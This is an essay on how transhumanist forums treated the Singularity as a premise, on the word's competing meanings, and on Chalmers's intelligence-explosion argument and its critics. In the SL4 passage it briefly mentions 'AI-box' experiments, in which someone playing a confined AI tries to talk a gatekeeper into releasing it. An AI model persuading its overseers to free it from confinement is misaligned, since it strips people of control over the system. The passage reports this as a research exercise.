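# The Singularity as a Premise of Transhumanist Forums: One or More, Sudden or Gradual, and How to Plan

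## The forums and the assumption they shared

In transhumanist writing, the Singularity is a transition to greater-than-human intelligence that radically changes civilisation. Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and from the early 1990s they used internet mailing lists, and later blogs, to argue about where that might lead. They disagreed about the Singularity's date, speed and route, and about whether anyone would survive it. But most came to assume that technology would bring at least one such transition, and that the useful thing to discuss was what people should do beforehand.

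### From von Neumann to Vinge

The term "singularity" is older than the forums. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge (1993) quoted the passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* and remarked that von Neumann apparently had in mind ordinary progress, without any greater-than-human intelligence.

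In *The Singularity*, Chalmers credits the basic argument for a singularity to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. Good argued that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion".

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, brought the two ideas together at a NASA symposium in March 1993. He expected the technical means for superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he saw four ways to get it. Computers might become intelligent by themselves. Large networks might "wake up" along with their users. A person and a computer might become so closely linked that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain directly. Vinge was confident partly because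 there were several routes, so one could fail and leave the others open.

Vinge also thought that nobody could stop it, because each advance in automation gives its owner such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a country which bans it merely lets someone else have it first. "But if the technological Singularity can happen, it will," he wrote. He meant the "if". The same essay describes how the Singularity might fail to happen, for instance because engineers never manage to automate the design work that further hardware progress needs. Some of his readers on the forums were less careful about this condition.

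### The Extropians list and Hanson's exchange

The Extropians were transhumanists who gathered around the philosopher Max More in the early 1990s, and most of the early argument took place on their mailing list. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young AI theorist who posted there, described it fondly in *LIST* (Yudkowsky, 1999). He gave its favourite topics as spectacular pieces of technology, impressive feats of reasoning, futuristic science and psychology, anarcho-capitalist ethics, and policy for the remote future.

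In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to get this group to focus on one idea. He felt that conversations about the Singularity ranged too widely for anyone to stay on a point long enough to test it. As Hanson describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he asked 34 people to comment specifically on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join an open debate on the Extropians list.

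The thirteen commenters included the science-fiction writers Gregory Benford and David Brin; Damien Broderick, an Australian author with a book on the subject; the philosophers More and Nick Bostrom; and the quantum theorist Michael Nielsen. The others were Hanson, Yudkowsky, Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter, Anders Sandberg and Damien Sullivan. Good was invited but did not comment. Neither did the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson or the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler.

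The participants had trouble keeping the debate to one subject. In the surviving selection of fifteen posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Hanson complained after five days that lots of people saw "big fast change coming" but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. Vinge then restated his position, saying that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that once it exists, progress will be harder to understand than any past advance. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had thought Vinge had a specific concept backed by analysis, but he now concluded that Vinge meant only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge was not willing to defend his opinions on how soon or how fast.

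This was a little harsh, because Vinge's second claim is more than "big changes", and by Vinge's own count it was the one commentators attacked most often. But Hanson was right that people kept replacing Vinge's Singularity with their own. Yudkowsky made the same point in a parody of the King James Bible. In it, the Singularity appears to a mathematician as a breakdown of models, to an economist as rapid but knowable growth, and to Yudkowsky as the triumph of intelligence, and they are still debating in the last verse.

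### The lists that followed

Other people on the Extropians list were tired of debate. Yudkowsky recorded three recurring complaints: there was too little discussion of what to do now, nobody in the discussion had the resources to act, and too many posts were poor. In April 1999 he announced a separate list for Singularitarians, who shared the aim of bringing about the Singularity as fast as possible.

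Mark Plus, another Extropian, coined the word "Singularitarian" in 1991 for anyone who believed in the concept of the Singularity. Under Yudkowsky it came to mean an activist, and that sense stuck. Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)* defines a Singularitarian as a person who "advocates and works to produce the Singularity", and adds that someone can expect the event without being a Singularitarian.

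Yudkowsky vetted every applicant. He hoped to attract internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers. He admitted that the movement had more brains than money, so he would relax his standards for "any random millionaire" who was interested. He wanted announcements, business proposals, requests for web space, and data on how ordinary people reacted to the idea. A member could publish an opinion piece, another could respond, and the author could answer. After that, anyone who wanted to continue had to move the argument to the Extropians list or wait at least a week and post a counter-article of equal quality.

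SL4, the next list in the line, took its name from Yudkowsky's scale of "shock levels", which sorts ideas about the future. Level 0 is present-day technology. Level 1 includes virtual reality and living to a hundred, and level 2 includes an end to ageing and travel between planets. Level 3 includes nanotechnology and human-equivalent AI, and level 4 is the Singularity. *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels*, a notice from the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, invited readers to find the level they could face with "calm acceptance". Lower levels should look boring to them and higher ones flaky. The notice added that no level was the correct one, which is fair, because the scale measures comfort with an idea rather than whether a forecast is true. Members of SL4 discussed AI and decision theory. One member, Justin Corwin, reported on his "AI-box" experiments, in which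 a person playing a confined AI tries to talk a human gatekeeper into letting it out.

Wei Dai's everything-list belonged to the same circle, though it was about the theory that every possible universe exists. Dai (2010), in *everything-list and the Singularity*, told the list's members how much interest in this theory overlapped with interest in the Singularity. Of the three authors he had cited in the list's founding invitation, Bostrom and the cosmologist Max Tegmark now sat on the advisory board of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and Jürgen Schmidhuber had spoken at its 2009 conference. When Dai visited the institute for a workshop on decision theory, he found that many people there had been reading his list for years.

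By then Dai was having most of his discussions on LessWrong, a blog about human rationality that Yudkowsky effectively controlled and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute sponsored. He liked the voting on posts and comments, the threads, and the members' fairly strict standards of clarity and logic. Posting on SL4 stopped as LessWrong grew.

### Taking a claim as a premise

A group can take a claim as a premise without proving it, and without all of its members believing it. A town's flood committee, for example, doesn't debate at every meeting whether the river can rise. Its members discuss walls and pumps, and anyone who wants to argue about the river has to do so elsewhere. This saves a lot of time, but the members also stop testing the claim, so if it is wrong, they may be the last to find out.

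The Singularitarian list is the clearest case. Yudkowsky wrote in its description that it was not for "discussion of the Singularity proper". He also excluded questions about whether a future is desirable in principle and any question that did not bear on an immediate choice. Applicants without an obvious claim to membership had to say how long they had known about the Singularity and which projects interested them, but not whether they thought it would happen, or why. Still, these rules restricted discussion more than belief. Yudkowsky called the excluded questions "entirely legitimate" and sent them to the Extropian list, and he required only a slight interest from people with money or skills.

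Worley went further, writing in his FAQ that people should care about the Singularity because "it is what is going to happen". He says Singularitarians regard it as inevitable, which is why they put their effort into making it safe. If it hasn't come by 2030, he writes, most Singularitarians would conclude that some disaster had probably prevented it, which leaves almost no room for the technology simply not working. He suggests that frightened readers may have mild future shock, which should pass. He invites objections and says a Singularitarian without a good answer will admit it, but he wants critics to read well beyond the FAQ first.

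Newcomers got a similar message elsewhere. On its chat room page, SL4 described the room as sometimes friendly to beginners, unlike the mailing list, and warned that the helpful stranger answering a question there might think the Singularity was a kind of fish. According to Dai, new members of LessWrong had to know probability theory and the psychology of bias before posting, and especially before disagreeing with anyone. This is weaker evidence, because the required reading he mentions is about how to reason, and a person could master all of it and still doubt the Singularity.

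On the everything-list, by contrast, nobody had agreed to take the Singularity as a premise, and members argued about the claim itself in a short, inconclusive exchange. Three weeks after Dai's message, a member who signed as Skeletori argued that self-improvement is a search problem too hard to run away as Good imagined. After Jason Resch replied at length, Skeletori conceded that a large speed-up was quite believable, having misunderstood what "runaway" meant. Bruno Marchal thought that, by his definition of intelligence, the Singularity had already happened.

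Hanson's exchange didn't require anyone to accept the premise, but most of the commentators seem to have accepted much of it. Vinge noticed that the commentaries gave little attention to the objection he usually met, that no one could build a machine with a human-level mind, so he made the case for it himself. He imagined an analyst in 2050 explaining why it had been obvious all along that nothing would happen: software had failed to keep pace with hardware, and every attempt at a really complex system had ended in a fiasco. That so few of the thirteen commentators raised this objection is limited evidence of agreement, because Hanson had picked people who were interested in the future. Also, 21 of his 34 invitees wrote nothing, including Gunther Stent, who had predicted that progress would level off.

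Vinge was also uneasy about how attractive the premise was. He said he was moved by Yudkowsky's comment, which argued that the Singularity was both good and very nearly inevitable. But he noted that many of the most successful ideologies have combined those two claims, whether or not either was true. He added that sometimes both are true, and suggested watching events and comparing them with the scenarios.

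### Whether, how fast and how many

"One or more Singularities" describes what these people assumed, though they seem not to have used the phrase. Yudkowsky and Worley wrote of "the Singularity" in the charter and the FAQ, as if there were one thing to accept or reject. The idea involves at least three questions: whether such a transition will happen, how fast it would be, and how many there would be.

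During the 1998 debate, Vinge set out three cases "for planning purposes" in one of the posts by Finney and colleagues. The Singularity might not happen, or might happen unrecognisably; there might be a hard takeoff; or there might be a soft one. Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level machine intelligence and something far beyond it. A hard takeoff takes hours to months, too fast for people to respond while it is happening, and a soft one takes years to decades. Vinge, whose essay had given the forums their premise, thought a very hard takeoff was the most likely outcome. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complex software.

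More's views best illustrate why these questions need separate answers. According to Vinge's summary, More found human-level AI fairly plausible but doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically, and that everything would then change within days or weeks. Someone who asked More whether he believed in "the Singularity" would have got a muddled answer, because the question combined these separate claims.

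Vinge's three cases don't cover the number of Singularities, although people in the debate knew that a similar question was open. Porter closed the fortnight with a spoof that listed the disputed questions and settled each by flipping a coin. One result was that Bostrom's "singleton thesis" is correct. A singleton is a single decision-making agency at the highest level, with no rival able to challenge it. The thesis concerns how many powers remain after a transition, which is a separate question from how many transitions there are, in different places or one after another. Someone certain that a Singularity is coming can still hold any view on either question.

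## What the word Singularity was used to mean

People who agreed that a Singularity was coming did not always expect the same thing, as Nick Bostrom pointed out in his comment for Hanson's 1998 exchange. He wrote that different authors used the word for different things, and that sometimes the same author did so on different occasions. More and Natasha Vita-More later included the comment in their anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* (2013), right after Anders Sandberg's chapter *Models of Technological Singularity*.

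### Bostrom's three claims

Bostrom found at least three separate ideas behind the word and named them Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Verticality is a point in time when technology develops so fast that a graph of progress looks almost like a vertical line. Superintelligence is the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence, which, taken literally, leaves out Vinge's biological route. Unpredictability is a point beyond which people can predict nothing, except perhaps what they can work out directly from physics.

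Any of these could happen without the others. Technology could advance very rapidly while people remained the most intelligent beings, or superhuman AI could arrive and change the world slowly. Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three, but he couldn't tell whether all were part of the definition. If superhuman AI arrived and technology advanced very rapidly, but people could still predict a good deal about the result, it would be unclear whether there had been no Singularity or one that Vinge had described wrongly.

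Bostrom called this "a purely verbal question", though one worth clearing up so that people didn't talk past one another. He is right that the name wouldn't change the events, but the wording matters more to a group that has adopted "there will be a Singularity" as a premise, because its members need to know what they have agreed to.

Hanson quoted Vinge on the Extropians list as considering Verticality, or very fast progress, "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, so it wasn't part of Vinge's definition. Hanson was also mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", though Vinge kept using the word. Vinge's more careful phrase was "qualitatively less understandable", which is a much weaker claim than Bostrom's Unpredictability. For example, a modern stock exchange is less understandable than a village market, but economists can still say plenty about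 it.

Bostrom doubted that Unpredictability would hold even if the other two claims were true, and he thought it a pity that some people had made it a defining feature of the Singularity. It is a very strong claim because it means that nobody before the Singularity could know what comes after, however hard they tried.

### Why "singularity", if nothing becomes infinite

In the slides for a conference talk, Vinge (2005) explained that by "singularity" he meant a place where some regularity is lost, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". A curve can have a singular point of this kind, such as a sharp cusp, without becoming infinite. He also had physics in mind, where a singularity is a place at which the rules change profoundly. He had told the 1998 commentators the same thing. Some readers had assumed he was predicting that technology would grow without limit, as the value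 of 1/x does when x shrinks towards zero, which mathematicians also call a singularity. Vinge admitted to McCluskey that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness.

In his 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge used the word for a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In 2005 he looked for a past change of similar size. He considered the printing press, agriculture and fire, but decided the closest was perhaps the rise of humankind among the animals.

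### Three varieties and three schools

Broderick, who called the Singularity "the Spike", used his comment in the 1998 exchange to pass on an attempt by Sandberg to sort out its varieties. As Broderick reports them, there are three:

- **The Transcension:** people become more than human, by augmenting themselves or by uploading their minds into computers, and turn into something completely different and unknowable.
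- **The Inflexion Point:** progress follows a huge S-shaped curve, and this is the place where it stops speeding up and starts to slow down.
- **The Prediction Horizon, or Wall:** after this date people can't predict or understand much of what is going on, because it gets too weird.

The Prediction Horizon is close to Bostrom's Unpredictability, but the others fit his scheme less neatly. The Transcension is about what happens to people, so a world in which machines became superhuman and left people as they were would have Superintelligence without a Transcension. The Inflexion Point can look like Verticality, because progress on an S-shaped curve is fastest at the inflexion. Someone living there might well see near-vertical progress and be wrong only about what came next. Broderick also warned against confusing the Transcension with the Prediction Horizon, since they look alike only because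 of our ignorance. People may be unable to see past a date without anything godlike happening after it.

Yudkowsky (2007) sorted believers in the Singularity into schools and attributed to each a modest core claim and a strong claim that goes well beyond it.

The accelerating change school includes the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that new technology speeds up further technological change, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, which people can use to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

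Yudkowsky assigned Vinge to the event horizon school. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, the source of all progress so far, and that the future will then differ in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you can't predict a smarter mind without being at least as smart yourself. For example, to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you have to play chess as well as it does.

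Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school. Its core claim is Good's feedback argument, extended to include people who use technology to improve their own intelligence. Its strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence surges far beyond the human level before it reaches physical limits.

The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who takes Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years, and extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099. If the strong event horizon claim is true, the forecaster can't do this, because he is trying to outguess a mind greater than his own. If the strong intelligence explosion claim is true, he can do it but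 will get the wrong answer, because progress will be much faster once the designers think at the speed of transistors. Yudkowsky doesn't spell it out, but these two claims also conflict with each other, because expecting intelligence to surge until it reaches physical limits is a prediction about a future that is supposed to be absolutely unpredictable.

Yudkowsky called the event horizon the word's original meaning, reasoning that Vinge had coined the word. This simplifies the history a little, because von Neumann had already used the word to describe ordinary technological progress.

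Yudkowsky refused to count the inflexion point as a school. An old Extropian FAQ had defined the Singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, and he asked what made that moment interesting apart from the definition, and what followed from it. His complaint about the FAQ is fair, but Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* gives an argument for the idea. The universe may hold only a finite number of useful facts. If so, new ones get harder to find as fewer remain, and the growth of knowledge has to slow.

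### Sandberg's nine meanings

The same overview lists nine meanings that Sandberg found in the literature, with some of the people who held them.

| Meaning | What happens | Proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil; the futurist John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | The computer scientist Gary Flake |
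| Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good; Yudkowsky |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Technology produces smarter-than-human intelligence | The Singularity Institute |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict | Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | The Jesuit thinker Teilhard de Chardin; the cyberneticists Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen |
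| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection pays better and better but becomes unstable, and ends in a crisis | The physicists Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West |
| Inflexion point | Growth stops accelerating and begins to slow | The Extropian FAQ; the forecaster Theodore Modis |
| Infinite progress | Progress in some domain becomes infinite in a finite time | Almost nobody |

Sandberg added that any of these might be local, if one machine or small group takes off, or global, if the whole economy changes. Each might also unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. People also disagreed about whether the important thing was a single event, a process or a long trend. Some critics wanted to drop the word.

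Most of the nine meanings fall into three groups, which are about accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Sandberg credits Bostrom with noticing these groups first. People often conflate them because the events could easily happen together, but there can be evidence for one and none for the others. Many writers have fitted curves to centuries of data on population, economic output or inventions, and *Models of Technological Singularity* warns that such data probably can't support or refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Showing that growth has been speeding up since the Stone Age therefore supports accelerating change, but gives hardly any reason to believe that an AI will redesign itself.

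### Some hard cases

One way to test these definitions is to describe a future and ask whether it contains a Singularity.

Bostrom would not call very fast progress from nanotechnology a singularity if it came without superintelligence, because people would still face huge problems in designing complex machines and medical instruments. He used "nanotechnology" to mean a mature form of molecular manufacturing, with machines that can assemble nearly anything. He expected it to make technological progress very fast by present standards, but thought it would take several years before nanotechnology made most things. Vinge agreed, and expected progress to level off as the design problems became too complicated. But during the list debate John Clark, whose message Hanson answers in one of the posts by Finney and colleagues, named nanotechnology as a path to the singularity separate from AI, and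 said that "you only need one path to go somewhere".

Clark has a good case if "Singularity" means accelerating change, but if it requires superhuman intelligence, Bostrom and Vinge are right and nanotechnology alone doesn't qualify, however impressive it is. The disagreement might not matter in practice, since Bostrom also thought nanotechnology would fairly soon lead to superintelligence by making powerful hardware easy to get.

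Superintelligence could also arrive but take a century to transform society. Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)*, describes a "linear takeover", in which machines overtake people without any acceleration. In its simplest form, human ability stays constant while machine ability rises at a steady rate and eventually passes it. This future has Superintelligence but lacks Verticality. It may also lack Unpredictability, because each generation would have decades to watch and adjust its forecasts. Vinge would probably have counted this as a Singularity, since he allowed for a soft takeoff in which even the beginning and end are debatable, so people living through one might not agree that it was happening.

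This case also explains why the premise could look obvious to some people and wild to others, because "There will be a Singularity" can express two different opinions. Hanson thought most thoughtful people would grant that superhuman AI may well appear if our descendants survive and go on improving their technology for another billion years. He found Vinge's timing radical, which put superhuman AI within a few decades and a transformed world within a few years after that.

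Chislenko argued in his 1998 comment that every prediction is made by some observer, so nobody can call the future unpredictable without saying for whom. He thought that the Singularity, in the sense of an unpredictable future, had already arrived for most people. They couldn't follow where technology was going, and further change of the same kind would confuse them about as much. Research groups with better models might still predict quite well. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it refers to an observer, allows many points of entry, and describes something that keeps moving away.

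Michael Lorrey took a similar view in another of the Extropians list posts by Finney and colleagues. He argued that people become smarter and see further as they approach the horizon, so it retreats and they never reach it. Vinge accepted that a person who became greater than human would regard the singularity as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" anyway, partly because "horizon" suggested that the same person was still there to look back. He pointed out that a child develops from a four-cell embryo, but that it would be strange to say the embryo had merely moved on to better things.

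Both sides have a point, but Chislenko's definition makes the premise true in a way that isn't very interesting. If a Singularity is whatever one observer can't follow, then nearly everyone has been through one, and it doesn't require a new kind of mind.

### Agreeing to different things

People could therefore endorse the statement "at least one Singularity will happen" and agree on very little. Suppose that over a century computing power doubles on schedule, machines gradually overtake people, and forecasters do about as well as they do now. A follower of Kurzweil could say that the Singularity had come as expected. Someone who had meant the strong form of the intelligence explosion, or an absolute prediction horizon, would say that it hadn't.

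In some senses of the word, the Singularity had already happened. Damien Sullivan told the Extropians list that companies were superintelligences, since they could produce things too complicated for any one mind to grasp, such as the Boeing 747. As far as superhuman beings were concerned, he wrote, "the Singularity happened already". This stretches the word a long way, because a company is very good at building airliners but no better than its staff at many other things. Sandberg's *Models of Technological Singularity* mentions an attempt by D. J. LePoire to fit an S-shaped curve to the history of physics, which put the midpoint at 1925. If the Singularity is the curve's inflexion point, physics passed it that year.

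These differences affect what people should do. Someone who expects progress to follow a smooth curve will prepare for a predicted date, while someone who expects an intelligence explosion will worry about the first machine that can improve itself, whenever somebody builds it. Someone who thinks the Singularity has already happened has nothing to prepare for. On a forum that has agreed not to discuss whether the Singularity will happen, these people can argue about plans for months before noticing that they disagree about the event itself.

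Later writers in the same circle used the word more carefully. The LessWrong wiki describes the Singularity as a term "with a number of different meanings" and adds that on the site it mostly refers to the intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser (2012) began a chapter by explaining what he was not claiming, because people associated the word with several ideas he did not want to defend. He then replaced the word with separate claims, including that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100, and that if it comes, there is a good chance that an intelligence explosion will turn it into something vastly superhuman. A reader can accept the first claim and reject the second, as More had wanted to do in 1998.

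## The argument that at least one Singularity will happen

The best-known argument for expecting a Singularity is still Good's. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than people at all intellectual work, would design better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He thought people would then never need to invent anything else.

Good's reasoning has two gaps. He assumes the ultraintelligent machine already exists, without giving a reason to think that anyone will build one. He also assumes that a machine able to design better machines would lead to an intelligence explosion, but it might not design them, or each new design might improve on the last by less and less. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers tried to fill both gaps by breaking the argument into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which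 premise is wrong.

### The argument in numbered form

Chalmers distinguishes three grades of machine. He calls a machine AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. Unless a defeater intervenes, people will build AI before long.
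2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, on the same condition.
4. So, barring defeaters, superintelligence will arrive before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers knew that some people would say "within days" for the last step, but he wanted premises that a cautious reader could accept.

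A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples are nuclear war, a shortage of resources, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. Chalmers didn't define a defeater as anything that would stop a Singularity, because that would make his conclusion, that there will be a Singularity unless there are defeaters, nearly true by definition.

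This clause matters to a group that takes the Singularity as a premise, because a person can accept Chalmers's whole argument and still think a Singularity unlikely if they expect a war or a ban. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters involved motivation. People might decide not to build AI, or superhuman machines might decline to build successors, either because their designers made them that way or because successors wouldn't serve their interests.

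Getting from his conclusion to the forums' premise also requires a reason to think that nothing will get in the way. Vinge had argued that a country that bans the technology merely lets someone else have it first. Chalmers heard a similar argument from cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, who agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first. This is a good reason to doubt that one country would stop alone. It is less convincing against an agreement among all the countries able to build the machine, and it has no bearing on disasters.

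### Human-level AI

One of Chalmers's two arguments for human-level AI relies on brain emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. The brain appears to be a machine, meaning a system of parts that obey physical laws. People keep getting better at simulating such systems, so they will probably be able to simulate a brain, and the result would count as AI.

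Several philosophers and scientists have denied that this could work. John Lucas and Roger Penrose argued that human thought is more than computation, and Hubert Dreyfus argued that it is more than following rules. Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. If Penrose is right that the brain exploits unusual quantum processes, engineers might build a device that exploits them too. John Searle and Ned Block objected that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a machine that does the work of a superintelligence will change the world whether or not it understands anything. He allows that something nonphysical might help to run the brain and be impossible to copy, though he sees little evidence for it.

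Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without any foresight, so people, who can plan ahead, should manage it much faster. This is decent evidence that human-level AI is possible, but weaker evidence that people will build it within centuries, because evolution took billions of years and acted on organisms across the whole planet. Chalmers also admits that every approach to AI had turned out surprisingly hard, and that many of the failed predictions had looked reasonable when people made them.

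Critics of the Singularity have opposed this premise less than one might expect. More had no doubt that someone would achieve human-level AI. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh (2016) predicted machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years, but did not expect runaway growth. Both objected to what was supposed to happen once such machines existed.

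### From human-level to superhuman AI

Chalmers supports the step from AI to AI+ with the idea of an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody has found that improving the process produces geniuses. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because once an emulation is accurate, extra accuracy doesn't make it more intelligent. Machine learning and artificial evolution do look extendible, since people can improve the algorithm and run it for longer. Chalmers thinks AI will come from an extendible method, or from a method like emulation that soon helps people find an extendible one.

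More doubted in 1998 that this step would be quick or automatic. He granted that engineers could speed up a human-level AI, but argued that it would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, and would still have a limited imagination and lose track of long chains of reasoning. A community of people, he argued, can already match a fast individual by dividing up the work. He also pointed out that cognitive scientists, with human-level intelligence all around them, had not used it to make anyone much smarter.

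That last point is a good one, but people who build an AI by machine learning can change the algorithm and train the system again, whereas human cognitive scientists can't rewrite the brain and test the new version the following week. More's timetable is also closer to Chalmers's than it first appears. More thought that enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, and either years or decades would satisfy the premise of "within decades". His objection was aimed at Vinge, who expected the whole process to finish much sooner.

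Walsh makes three objections that bear on this step. The first, which he borrows from Vinge, is that faster hardware alone won't make a machine more intelligent, just as a dog that thinks faster still won't play chess. This is true, but Chalmers had already stipulated that extra speed doesn't count as extra intelligence.

Walsh next asks why runaway improvement should start at human intelligence. Human ability covers a wide range, and scientists have repeatedly shown that people are less special than they thought. One could answer that humans are special because they can design intelligent machines, but Walsh says this assumes what it is meant to prove, that people are clever enough to start the process. He's right that nobody knows this in advance. But Chalmers's argument doesn't require the process to start at human level. He notes that it could start with a system well below that level,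 provided the system could improve itself.

Walsh's third objection, which he considered one of the strongest, was that a system can be good at a task without being good at improving its own performance. A system might learn to recognise speech superbly and be no help in improving the learning algorithm. Walsh wrote that deep learning, the method behind the AI advances of the time, had not improved itself, and that people had worked out every improvement to its algorithms through hard effort. He quoted Chalmers's claim that people would probably be able to improve a learning algorithm soon after it produced AI, and asked why anyone should expect this. It was a fair question in 2016, when there was hardly any evidence of AI contributing to AI research.

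### From superhuman AI to superintelligence

For the last step, Chalmers turns Good's argument into an induction. Suppose people build a machine 10% more intelligent than they are. If this makes it a proportionately better designer, it can build a machine 10% more intelligent than itself, which can do the same. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, the machines reach it in 49 generations.

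The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only has to hold for enough generations to reach a Singularity. But if each generation's gain is half the previous one (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the machines never become more than about 21% more intelligent than the people who started the process.

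Hanson raised this problem in 1998. He thought many people were imagining an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1% smarter, with each improvement equally hard. On that assumption, the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Schools, for example, teach the most valuable concepts early, so further schooling eventually adds less, even though students also learn how to learn. Hanson noted that computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because design tasks had also become harder.

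Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this type, but he replies that a 10% increase in intelligence would probably lead to breakthroughs worth much more than 10%. His example is Alan Turing, whose advantage over an average person was fairly small but made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds this example very weak support for such a large claim. It comes from a single moment near the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. Using it as evidence also confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, and his achievement might show that his design ability was far above average rather than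 slightly above it. I think Thorstad is right, because one example from the 1930s or 1940s can't show what happens in the fortieth generation of machines.

He also gives five reasons to doubt that growth would stay fast:

- **Burden of proof:** sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim, so it needs extraordinary evidence.
- **Harder ideas:** research is like fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. US regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one per billion in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
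- **Bottlenecks:** if engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process and can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster.
- **Physical limits:** chips need energy, factories and capital, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- **Poor conversion:** exponential growth in computing power has brought, at best, steady linear gains at tasks such as chess, Go and weather prediction.

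The objection that ideas get harder to find is the most important, because it applies to any researcher. Thorstad argues that ideas run out because of the problem being studied, so handing the problem to a machine doesn't help. But his own example of Moore's law also supports the other side. From 1971 to 2014 research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, yet chips kept improving on schedule because companies put in far more labour and money. In an intelligence explosion, the machines would supply the extra labour. The argument therefore depends on whether research effort grows fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty.

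Thorstad mainly disputes sustained exponential or hyperbolic growth, and doesn't claim that an explosion is physically impossible. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) also finds growth towards infinity harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Chalmers doesn't need infinite growth and allows decades, but going as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice in that time would still take very fast growth.

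Walsh adds that intelligence may have limits, and that no increase in computing power will solve an undecidable problem. He concedes that humans may be nowhere near the limit, and Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to it. A machine could also far exceed human intelligence without solving undecidable problems.

Walsh and Chalmers both recognise that the argument depends on how people measure intelligence, since exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on a logarithmic one. Chalmers therefore offers a version that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It requires an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another ability people care about, such as scientific reasoning, that improves along with it. Its weak point is that machines might become excellent programmers while remaining mediocre at everything else.

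### AI that does AI research

By 2026, companies that build AI had reported some evidence about these steps, and GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* gives two examples. Anthropic said that in August 2026 its systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI said in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days.

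These reports weaken Walsh's objection that skill at a task doesn't carry over to improving the learner, and they support the step from human-level to superhuman AI. They are much weaker evidence for the step to superintelligence, because a company could automate all its research and still find that each new system was a smaller improvement than the last.

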